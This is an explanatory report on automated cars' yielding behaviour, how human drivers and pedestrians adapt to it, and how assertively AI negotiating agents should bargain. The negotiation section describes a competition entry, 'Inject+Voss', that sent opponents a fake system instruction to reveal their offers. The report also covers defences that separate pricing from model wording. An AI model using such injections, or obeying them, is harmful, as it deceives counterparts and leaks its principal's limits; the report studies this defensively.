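A team that makes its car yield less can't quickly learn from injury crashes whether the change was a mistake. In the first half of 2026, Waymo had about 0.6 of these crashes per million miles. If a new setting raised that rate by 20%, the team would need roughly 700 million miles under each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with the usual 5% significance test. Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, so the comparison would take its whole fleet almost seven years. Detecting a doubling would take about five months, and by then the new setting would have caused about 25 extra injury crashes.

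The team therefore also needs to measure events that are more common than injuries, or that crash data leave out.

| What to measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How often other drivers brake hard or swerve just after the car merges or sets off | The car takes gaps that are too small |
| The distance to a pedestrian when the car starts moving again | The car sets off too soon |
| Crashes from behind, sorted by whether a human driver would have stopped there | The car hesitates or brakes without good reason |
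| Time spent stopped in a traffic lane when there was a safe way past | The car holds up other people |
| Seconds of delay to each emergency vehicle it meets | The car fails to clear the way |
| School buses passed illegally, as a share of the stopped buses it meets | The car goes ahead when it should wait |
| Requests to remote staff, the time they take to answer and how often they are wrong | The car relies too heavily on human help |

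Rates per encounter are more useful than rates per mile for rare situations. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations came within about seven weeks. NHTSA put the fleet's driving that autumn at about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no stopped school bus. Parents need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed.

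The fairest way to compare the old and new settings is to assign them at random to cars on the same streets in the same weeks, with all other software identical. Comparing the months before and after the change would mix its effect with the effects of new cities, roads and software. The team should set limits in advance, such as how much extra hard braking it will accept in return for less time blocking traffic. Hard braking is only a stand-in for danger, so the team also has to check whether places with more of it have more crashes.

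A team should repeat its tests of how far the car yields whenever an update changes the car's predictions, even if the yielding rules stay the same. Waymo's cars began passing school buses after such an update. The team should also repeat the tests months after a new setting goes into service, because people learn what to expect from the cars. Some already accept smaller gaps in front of a Waymo than in front of a human driver.

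## Checking how road users adapt to automated cars

Millard-Ball's crossing game predicts that people will take advantage of a car that always stops. Laboratory experiments in some countries support this prediction, but there is less evidence from real roads, and it is harder to interpret.

### Games for money

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with another person or an AI agent. The players expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people. They still cooperated less with the AI agents, but only when this served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not AI agents.

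The clearest test is the Trust game. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Since the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, taking the 100 points can't be a precaution against being cheated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, both players choose at the same time, so a player may refuse to cooperate simply out of fear that the other will refuse too.

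In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan each play one of these two games once, and compared the results with those of 604 people in the United States from the earlier research. The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same role. The table gives the share of players who cooperated.

| Game and role | US, with a person | US, with AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI |
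|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American second players were less than half as likely to repay an AI agent's cooperation as a person's. In Japan the rate fell from 66% for a person to 56% for an AI agent, but the data are compatible with anything from a large drop to a slight rise. The evidence that the two countries differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that nobody in Japan exploits AI. Among players who had exploited an AI agent, the Japanese reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for the Americans.

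Other experiments had results similar to the American ones. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people behave more selfishly towards computerised players and try to exploit them. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people facing an AI partner made choices that reduced payoffs in all five games tested.

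In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Deroy, a philosopher and the senior author of the 2021 paper, applies the paper's findings to traffic and warns that autonomous cars will create traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them in. But exploiting the AI agent gained an American second player only about 60 cents and kept no passenger waiting. Each person also played only once, so these two games can't show how people act once they know a machine.

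### Drivers whose cars steer for them

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied repeated encounters in which pairs of people remotely drove small robotic vehicles and had to decide who would go straight and who would swerve. According to slides from AIST (2025), a Japanese research institute, a player who goes straight while the other swerves earns b, anyone who swerves earns b − c, and both earn nothing if they both go straight.

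With b = 3 and c = 1, two players who always swerve earn 2 each per round. If they take turns going straight, they average 2.5, but each has to trust the other to swerve next time.

The researchers gave drivers automatic braking, automatic steering, both or neither, with or without a way to send messages. The published data, *Chicken game with safety assistance*, cover 150 pairs. According to a summary by Sony CSL, a research laboratory, automatic braking made people give way more often. Automatic steering led them to put their own gain first and completely prevented them from developing mutually beneficial habits. Messaging did not help, because people with automatic steering hardly used it. The effect of automatic steering lasted even after people stopped using it.

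Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues ran a follow-up with 120 pairs, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025). They found that driving physical cars encouraged cooperation more than driving virtual ones, but that automatic steering outweighed this benefit. They attribute the effect of automatic steering to drivers having less need to coordinate with each other.

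The experiments suggest that a safety feature can weaken people's habit of taking turns with each other, which researchers would miss if they studied only the automated cars. These drivers were using the automation themselves, so the experiments don't show how someone treats an approaching driverless taxi.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found that drivers leave less room when they cut in front of a Waymo than in front of a human driver. They searched 25,906 clips, each 9.1 seconds long, from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recordings made by Waymo's cars. They found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 of one cutting in front of another human driver nearby. They measured the accepted gap in each case as the distance between the back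 of the vehicle cutting in and the front of the vehicle behind it, at the moment the vehicle cutting in entered the lane.

The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The cut-ins in front of the Waymo happened at higher speeds, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cut-ins where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40–65 kilometres per hour. The medians were then 7.51 and 9.25 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle covers those distances in about 0.54 and 0.67 seconds.

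The two groups overlap a great deal. In random pairs of cut-ins from the full sample, one from each group, the gap in front of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

A smaller gap is not necessarily more dangerous. Gaps of less than 10 metres were more common in front of the Waymo than in front of human drivers (68.0% compared with 51.8%), but gaps of less than 5 metres were rarer (9.1% compared with 14.4%). In 91% of cases the Waymo was not closing on the vehicle that cut in. Vehicles cutting in were typically 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 kilometres per hour faster than human drivers.

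Under the RSS formula, the extra speed of the vehicle in front shortens the safe following distance by about 1.6 metres, from 17.0 to 15.4, with the rear car at 50 kilometres per hour and the same example values for braking and response time as before. That nearly cancels the 1.7-metre difference between the speed-matched gaps. Both median gaps are still well below the safe distance, so under RSS the car behind would have to respond in either case.

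This reassuring interpretation depends on which vehicle was faster, and the paper contradicts itself about that. It describes the larger speed difference as drivers approaching the Waymo at a higher "closing speed", although a faster vehicle in front pulls away. Elsewhere it says that in the 91% of cases the Waymo was at least as fast as the vehicle cutting in, so the gap would have been steady or shrinking. But a time to collision can be calculated only when the gap is closing, and the researchers could calculate one in only 61 of the 706 cases. Both this and their plot of speed ratios fit with the vehicle in front usually being faster.

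Other figures raise doubts. The median "minimum distance" during the lane change is 12.10 metres for the Waymo, which is larger than the median gap at entry. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, because the minimum is taken over a period that includes the moment of entry. The researchers may have measured one distance between bumpers and the other between the centres of the vehicles. The median lane change also lasted only 0.6 seconds, just above the detector's lower limit of 0.5 seconds, while the paper's detailed example took 2.5 seconds. Some of the detected cut-ins may therefore be fragments of lane changes or tracking errors.

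The comparison also leaves out the gaps that drivers turned down. If a Waymo leaves 20 metres in front of it and a human driver leaves 30, drivers may cut in closer to the Waymo simply because they have less room. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo's following distance may affect the result, and say it keeps a larger gap than human drivers do, which makes it harder to know how much room each driver had. They also acknowledge that their sample of human drivers includes vehicles up to 75 metres from the Waymo, which may have been in different traffic.

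The recordings also have problems. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) note that the recordings mostly show driving from before 2021. Waymo's software smooths each vehicle's path using later as well as earlier measurements, which can hide sudden braking. The researchers compared the dataset with footage of driverless taxis they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. Short following times and hard braking were more common in the Phoenix footage. The comparison was small, with only 13 lane changes from Phoenix, and it can't separate the effect of smoothing from changes in the software or differences between cities.

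The dataset therefore doesn't show how drivers have responded to Waymo's more assertive style since 2025. Its nine-second clips also can't show the same driver meeting a Waymo for the first time and the fiftieth. The study is evidence that drivers treated Waymo's cars slightly differently several years ago, but not that their behaviour changed with experience.

### Exploitation or justified trust

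Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, and both could be true. Drivers may exploit the Waymo because they know it will not accelerate to close the gap. Or they may trust it to brake smoothly and reliably, in which case they are right that a given gap is less risky in front of it.

Gaps below 5 metres are rare, which fits trust a little better, since a driver who is sure that the car will always make room has less reason to avoid a tight gap. However, the researchers suggest that the Waymo's braking may itself prevent such gaps.

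If drivers are exploiting the car, the team might make it hold its position more often. But if drivers are relying on its good braking, making it less predictable would remove a safety benefit. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, which would give the car more time to react but might lead more drivers to cut in.

To tell exploitation from trust, researchers need to compare automated and human-driven cars that pose the same risk. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, attempted this with 36 people who delivered pizzas in virtual reality. Participants could wait for traffic to pass or jaywalk in front of an oncoming car. The automated cars always stopped, but human drivers stopped only if the participant signalled to them, and then only half the time.

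When participants did not know whether the human driver would stop, their estimated chance of crossing was 73% in front of an automated car and 26% in front of a human-driven one. In cases where the risk was similar, the figures were 71% and 72%. People seemed to be responding to the lower risk, and were apparently no more willing to take advantage of a machine than of a human driver.

This second result is less certain than the first because it leaves out 336 of the 860 crossings, including those where people stepped out in front of a human driver without signalling. The people who signalled may have differed from those who did not. Participants also rated the experience's realism below the scale's midpoint, and no one could be hurt.

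Other people in the scene had a large effect on whether participants crossed. For both kinds of car combined, the chance of crossing was 38% when the participant was alone, 16% when a police officer was present, and 74% when another pedestrian began to cross. Pedestrians could therefore cross in front of automated cars much more often in a city where jaywalking is common than in one where it is rare, even if people in both cities trust the cars equally.

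*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019) describes another virtual-reality experiment, in which 30 people, mostly students, crossed in front of cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively. Driving style affected how much people trusted the cars, and the size of the effect depended on whether the crossing had a traffic light. Trust was also strongly correlated with where people looked, how close they came to a collision and how long they spent jaywalking, so changes in these measures could show that trust is changing.

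Not every experiment finds that people are bolder around automated cars. Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which pedestrians hesitated more in front of automated cars in some conditions. Those pedestrians seemed to rely mainly on how the car moved, whether or not it was automated.

### Following and changing lanes

Drivers also seem to follow automated cars more closely. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) summarises several studies of this. In a field test with 18 people, Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways (the time between one vehicle and the next) around an automated car, although their car-following did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues found shorter and steadier headways behind Lyft's automated cars in recordings of ordinary traffic.

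Zhao and colleagues found that drivers behaved differently behind an automated car only if they could see that it was automated. This suggests that people were reacting to what they believed about the car, and perhaps not to how it moved. A test with an unmarked car may therefore miss the effect.

It is unclear whether this makes traffic safer. In a test with nine drivers, Mahdinia and colleagues found that automated cars could make traffic more stable and reduce the risk of a crash. Wen and colleagues, whose work Alhuraish and colleagues cite, found that drivers followed Waymo's cars more closely but drove more erratically behind them. A driver who follows more closely has less time to react if the car ahead brakes for something the driver has not seen. This could contribute to Waymo's rear-end crashes, but these studies do not show that it does.

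Chung and colleagues analysed 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo dataset. They used a clustering program to sort drivers into two groups, which they labelled cooperative and defective, and found that Waymo's cars were more often cooperative than human drivers. They then estimated what each side gained from each choice. Only about 4% of lane changes put the driver changing lanes in a social dilemma, where each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do so. About 11% put the driver behind in one. The pessimistic prediction about pedestrians is based on the game of chicken, which was rare.

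In simulations of repeated lane changes, cooperation increased over time no matter how many of the cars were automated. This contradicts the prediction that exploitation would grow, but it depends on the estimated payoffs and the assumed rule for how drivers learn. The paper presents the work mainly as a method because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

### Getting used to an assertive car

People also adapt to cars designed to influence their driving. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues tested a car that planned its moves with the leader-and-follower method of Sadigh and colleagues. The car was programmed to slow the other driver down without causing a collision, for example by merging in front of them, and its plans relied on people reacting the same way every time.

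Forty-five people chose online whether to yield to the automated car or pass it, and ten others drove in a simulator. Each person met the car 36 times, split equally between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. At first the car often got people to yield. By the end, the online participants passed it more often and the simulator drivers covered more distance. The simulator drivers had practised without the automated car until they consistently reached expert scores, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change.

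The roundabout was an exception in the online test. People rarely yielded to the car there, even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence to lose.

The researchers then tried to make a robot's influence last. In one experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone. One version always backed away when a person came within a fixed distance. The other switched at random between backing away early and late, so that people could not learn when it would yield. Over 25 encounters with each version, the unpredictable version spent significantly less time backing away.

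In another experiment, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the car, meeting each 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The first used the original method, and the second added random variation to its movements. Drivers learned to work around both. The third tracked how each driver's strategy was changing and planned for those changes. It kept slowing people down on the highway and was still crossing the intersection first at the end. Drivers found it the hardest to predict.

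The third car caused fewer collisions at the intersection than the other two, but on the highway it had about as many as the version with random movements. The experiment measured success partly by how much the car slowed people down, which is rarely a good aim on a public road. A car that stays influential by being hard to predict also makes it harder for other drivers to plan safely around it. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should allow automated cars some variation in behaviour to discourage people from exploiting them. Varying how readily a car lets others merge would be far less risky than varying whether it stops for someone on a crossing.

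An automated car may be able to keep its turn at an intersection without surprising people. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed a virtual-reality experiment in which 50 drivers from New York met three kinds of automated car at an intersection with yield signs. One always yielded, one never did, and the third decided when to go using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. The table shows how often the human driver crossed first, based on totals of the paper's counts.

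| Automated car | Car had right of way | Driver had right of way | Right of way unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Responds to the driver | 45% | 69% | 60% |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% | 6% |

With the car that always yielded, drivers usually went first even when it was the car's turn. But in about a quarter of all encounters they held back long enough for the car to go, so even with a fully conservative policy, it was not clear to every driver what the car would do. The car that never yielded almost always went first, including when it should have waited. Right of way made the most difference to who went first with the responsive car, so that policy best preserved the usual rules about whose turn it is.

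Broaddus and colleagues also modelled drivers' pedal use from both vehicles' recent movements. When right of way was unclear, drivers accelerated earlier if the car always yielded. In another scenario, drivers accelerated if the car never yielded, though they would have braked for the other two cars, apparently because they expected it to clear the intersection quickly. On a real road, this could cause a crash if the car then stopped for a pedestrian.

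The analysis combines all encounters with each kind of car, so it shows how drivers react to each policy but not how their reactions changed with practice. Sagheb and colleagues show that such reactions can change within a few dozen encounters.

### What to track after release

A team that wants to know whether people are adapting to its cars needs more detail than crash totals or average gaps can provide.

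| What to track | Why a simpler figure could mislead |
|---|---|
| Gaps that drivers turn down as well as those they take | The gaps they take depend on how much room the car leaves |
| Whether the gap is closing after a cut-in, and how hard the car has to brake | A short gap may be harmless if the vehicle in front is pulling away |
| The headway of drivers behind the car | People may trust the car more without ever cutting in |
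| The share of waiting pedestrians who step out in front of the car | The number who step out also rises when more people are on the street |
| How often people yield when the car edges forward, by month | A good average over the year can hide a steady decline |
| How often people take turns when no automated car is involved | Habits between human drivers may change too |

The team should also ask other drivers about their experience, because a driver can avoid a collision and still find the encounter stressful. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had people in a merging simulator press buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt. The researchers also recorded how often drivers looked at the other vehicle, as a measure of mental effort. On public roads, the team could survey people who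 live where the cars operate.

All these measures need a comparison with human drivers. The best comparison would use ordinary cars with the same sensors on the same streets, which would remove many of the problems in the Waymo study. Comparing marked and unmarked automated cars would help show whether people are reacting to how the car moves or to knowing that it is automated. Some companies have already run trials with unmarked cars to avoid harassment, according to Şahin and colleagues.

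To separate adaptation from other changes over time, the team can compare cities that companies entered at different times. If drivers cut in more closely in a city where the cars have run for two years than in one where they have just arrived, experience with the cars may be the reason. The evidence is stronger if drivers in the second city later start cutting in more closely too while the cars' software stays the same. The games in Japan and the United States suggest that results from one country may not hold in another.

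Collecting enough cut-ins should not take long. If 68% of the gaps in front of the car are currently below 10 metres, as in the Waymo study, the team would need about 1,300 cut-ins from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 73% with the usual 5% significance test. At the rate in that study's clips, this is about 120 hours of driving. It would probably take more hours in practice, because the dataset favours situations where vehicles interact, but a large fleet could still collect enough within days.

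People need much longer to learn. The drivers in the repeated-influence study changed their behaviour over 12 encounters in each setting. Someone who meets an automated car at a merge once a week would take almost three months to reach 12 encounters and about eight months to reach 36. The team should therefore take a baseline before the cars arrive, then check the measures weekly for the first three months and monthly for at least a year after that. It should restart the weekly checks whenever it changes how readily the cars yield. If it withdraws the cars from a city, it should keep measuring for a few months how human drivers there treat each other, because the effect of automatic steering in Shirado and colleagues' experiment outlasted the technology.

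## Setting how hard a negotiating agent pushes

A negotiating agent also has to decide how far to give way. Its owner gets a poor price if it concedes too early, but may get nothing if it holds out so long that the other side leaves.

Suppose an agent is selling a desk for an owner who would take as little as $60, to a buyer who would pay up to $100. These are the two sides' reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, so the range in which a deal is possible is $40 wide. The agent knows only its own end of that range. Its average gain is:

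average gain = chance of a deal × gain from each deal

An assertive agent that wins 60% of the range sells the desk for $84, a gain of $24. If it reaches a deal in 65% of its talks, it gains an average of $15.60 per talk. A conciliatory agent that wins 45% of the range gains $18 per sale, but if it reaches a deal in 90% of its talks, it averages $16.20. The assertive agent would need to reach a deal in more than 67.5% of its talks to beat that average.

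Failed talks count as zero because the reservation price should already reflect the owner's next-best option, such as a shop that pays $60 for used desks.

The table shows what happens to both agents when the buyers change. All the figures are invented.

| Buyers | Assertive agent | Conciliatory agent |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | Closes 65%, averages $15.60 | Closes 90%, averages $16.20 |
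| A fifth leave for reasons unrelated to the talks | Closes 52%, averages $12.48 | Closes 72%, averages $12.96 |
| 5% leave in each round, and the assertive agent takes 8 rounds while the conciliatory one takes 3 | Closes 43%, averages $10.35 | Closes 77%, averages $13.89 |
| Most have nowhere else to buy a desk, so few leave | Closes 85%, averages $20.40 | Closes 95%, averages $17.10 |

Both agents lose a fifth of their sales to buyers who leave for unrelated reasons, so the choice between the agents stays the same. Conciliation becomes more attractive when buyers might leave at any moment, because hard bargaining takes longer and gives them more chances to go. An agent can update its beliefs about a buyer during the talks, as the merging car did with the driver, but it may get no clear sign that a buyer dislikes pressure until the buyer has left.

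### AI agents bargaining with each other

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held at MIT in early 2025, in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed mainly in their instructions. They carried out 180,098 negotiations with each other. Some were only about price, such as the sale of a chair. Others were about rental or employment contracts, where both sides could gain by giving way on the issues they cared about least.

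A second model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). Warm agents reached more deals, so in the contract talks they earned more points overall than cold agents, despite earning fewer per deal. Dominant agents won better terms when they reached a deal but deadlocked more often. In talks about price alone, dominant agents still did better even when failed talks counted as zero.

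An agent can be both warm and dominant. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well on both deals and price. Another entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and struggled to win much because other agents kept walking away. Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, like the buyers in the last row of the table.

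The researchers did not assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

People designed the agents in the competition but did not negotiate. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the AI agents' ratings of how a negotiation felt with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.576, so the AI ratings account for about a third of the variation in the human ones. They take this as a sign that their findings extend to negotiations with people. But agreement about how a negotiation felt is weak evidence about how much pressure a person would accept before leaving.

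In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents again bargained on both sides, but the goods and their owners were real. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then traded in an office marketplace without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the results of one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

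Some employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid.

The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. Setting a high asking price is also a way of pushing, so controlling for asking price may remove part of the aggressive sellers' gain. Alternatively, those sellers may have had better items to sell.

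The choice of model had a clearer effect. In two of the markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku and saved buyers $2.45, at a median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

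Participants did not notice the disadvantage. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who used each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Customer satisfaction may therefore not reveal that an agent concedes too much, so a company that wants to find out has to compare prices for similar goods.

More recent models almost always reach a deal with each other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), 98.9% of 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between AI agents based on nine models ended in a deal. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against simulated buyers and sellers, including erratic and hardball ones. The leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the bargaining range they won.

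Such agents may have room to push harder. A desk seller that closes 98% of its talks and wins 45% of the range averages $17.64 per talk. If it won 60% instead, its deal rate could fall to 73.5% before it did worse. Zhang and colleagues also included talks in which no price suited both sides, so any agreement would leave someone worse off than walking away. A very high deal rate can therefore mean an agent accepts deals it should refuse.

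### People and AI in the same game

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in a trading game they ran in 2025. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player privately values the other colours at between 10 cents and $1. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both gain when the first trades a blue chip for one of the second's green chips. Each player makes three proposals per game.

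In the experiment, 216 people played in groups of three, and groups of AI agents then played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agents estimated the other players' values from the trades those players accepted or refused. In the three-colour version of the game, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and language-model agents achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% across the versions.

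People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other language models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the other players often refused.

Pushing hard worked in this game partly because a refusal did little harm. Nobody could leave, and the next player proposed another trade. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the Bayesian agents played only with each other. They correctly assumed that the others would accept any trade they profited from, but that assumption would be wrong for people who refuse unfair offers.

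*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models negotiating a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Pairs of people typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. When four small OpenAI models each played both buyer and seller, two of them typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer all of the $10,000 between the two limits. With three of the four models, the seller often revealed the lowest price it would accept.

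Human and model buyers also conceded differently. Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and measured how much of the talks the curve's steepest part covered. For human buyers it was about 36%, so they tended to hold their position, concede in a burst and then hold again. For one model's buyer it was 99%, so it conceded steadily almost throughout. The researchers then gave one side a better alternative or a tighter deadline. One model still settled at $225,000 in all six versions that included details of the house, whichever side had the advantage.

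How much an agent concedes by default depends on its model. For *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) asked ten language models to divide money with another player. In the Dictator game the other player has to accept the split, while in the Ultimatum game they can refuse it and leave both with nothing. Only five of the ten models offered more when the other player could refuse. Four were consistently more generous than people. A company that switches its negotiating agent to a new model should therefore remeasure how readily it concedes, even if the instructions stay the same.

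### People bargaining against an AI agent

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, over ten rounds. In each round, the first player made an offer. If the second player refused it, they made a counteroffer, and if that failed too, the first player made a final offer. Each delay reduced the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

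| Other player | Average opening offer made by people | Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 points | 85.3% |
| AI agent | 38.2 points | 86.0% |
| AI agent whose earnings could go to a person | 38.3 points | 97.6% |

People pushed slightly harder against the AI agent than against other people. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to people, but in only 9 of 130 to the agent. But they were about as willing to accept an unequal offer from the agent as from a person.

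They might have been able to push much harder. When an opening offer failed, 11 of 15 negotiations between two people ended with no deal, compared with only 5 of 38 between a person and the AI agent. After turning down a person's offer, the agent offered that person 58 points on average, which the delay reduced to about 35. People who turned down another person's offer countered with only 27, worth about 16 after the delay.

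A low opening offer was therefore less risky against the AI agent, but the players had little chance to learn this. The agent refused only 20 opening offers from the 26 people in that group. It also kept no memory of earlier rounds, so players could not gain or lose a reputation with it.

The rise to 97.6% suggests that people treat an AI agent more leniently when a human benefits from its earnings, as the owner of a negotiating agent does. But participants were told that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, and not told outright that the agent's points could go to someone else. Some may have accepted low offers in the hope of increasing their own pay.

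*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a larger gap. When people faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, they offered an average of 3.333 points to the "human" and 2.386 to the "AI". AI agents also offered less to opponents labelled AI, 2.583 points compared with 3.233. The gap changed little over ten rounds. An existing attitude towards the label would explain this better than players gradually learning that AI opponents give way.

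Other experiments have mixed results. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected unfavourable offers more often when they came from an AI. An AI agent that pushes hard could therefore lose deals that a person would have won with the same offer.

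In *Haggling with a bot* (2026; also summarised by Fu and colleagues), Chen and Huang had people playing retailers bargain with language-model suppliers over price and quantity. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange offers, without talking, the AI suppliers got higher prices at the human retailers' expense.

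These experiments suggest that people make somewhat lower offers to an AI agent. The evidence that people exploit its concessions is much weaker, and the gaps are smaller than the one American players showed in the Trust game. Qian and colleagues expect people to bargain more aggressively once they realise that language models concede easily. Testing that would require following people who deal with the same agent for months, but these experiments lasted at most ten rounds.

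### Keeping the price separate from the words

If a language model chooses both the price and the wording, a counterpart may be able to change the price with words alone. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found that an AI agent could raise its payoff by about 20% against another AI agent by pretending to be desperate, though that result concerns older models. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues varied whether simulated counterparts' messages reliably predicted how they would bargain, and found that current models still differ in how well they use such cues.

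A more direct trick worked in the MIT competition. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final, and promised it would not see the answers. It was among the best at winning a large share, but its opponents rated the experience very poorly. A person would probably have recognised the trick.

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, avoid this problem by having a formula set every price. The language model only puts the offers into words. Their system acts for a freight broker, who pays a carrier to move a load and wants to pay as little as possible. It raises its offer over the rounds:

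offer = lowest rate + (round / total rounds)^(1/β) × (target rate − lowest rate)

Here β sets how quickly the broker concedes, and is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. The system calculates β as 3 divided by the percentage gap between the lowest rate and the target, so the broker concedes faster when the gap is small, because there is less to save and closing the deal matters more. If the lowest rate is $1,800 and the target is $1,980, the gap is 10% and β is 0.3. By the fifth of ten rounds, the broker has conceded only a tenth of the range and offers $1,818. If the target were $1,827, the gap would be 1.5% and β would be 2, and the broker would have conceded 71% of the range by the same round.

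Market prices can change during the talks. If the target jumps to $2,160 after the fifth round, the wider gap lowers β to 0.15. The formula would then offer $1,812 in the sixth round, less than the broker's last offer of $1,818, and the carrier would probably see this as bad faith. The system instead finds the first round on the new curve where the offer is at least $1,818 and continues from there, so its next offer is $1,833. If the target falls below the last offer, the system repeats that offer.

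Nguyen and colleagues tested the system in 115,125 simulated negotiations. It never lowered an offer, and it reached about as many deals and saved about as much as a language model that set its own prices. Some simulated carriers walked away if the broker conceded too slowly, and others held out until just before the deadline. No people took part, and the loads were invented.

The separation protects the formula from persuasive messages, but the language model still has to read the carrier's offers correctly. It is also safer not to give the model the highest rate the broker would pay, since it can't reveal a figure it doesn't have. If the formula concedes on a schedule, a carrier that deals with the broker every week could learn the schedule and wait for the later, higher offers.

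Keeping tone separate from pricing also lets a team make the agent friendlier without making it concede more on price. The MIT results suggest that this could help, but it needs testing with people. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites one study in which warm communication led to worse results in negotiations over price, and another in which displays of positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and win concessions. To test this, a team could randomly assign a warm or neutral tone while the formula sets prices the same way for both.

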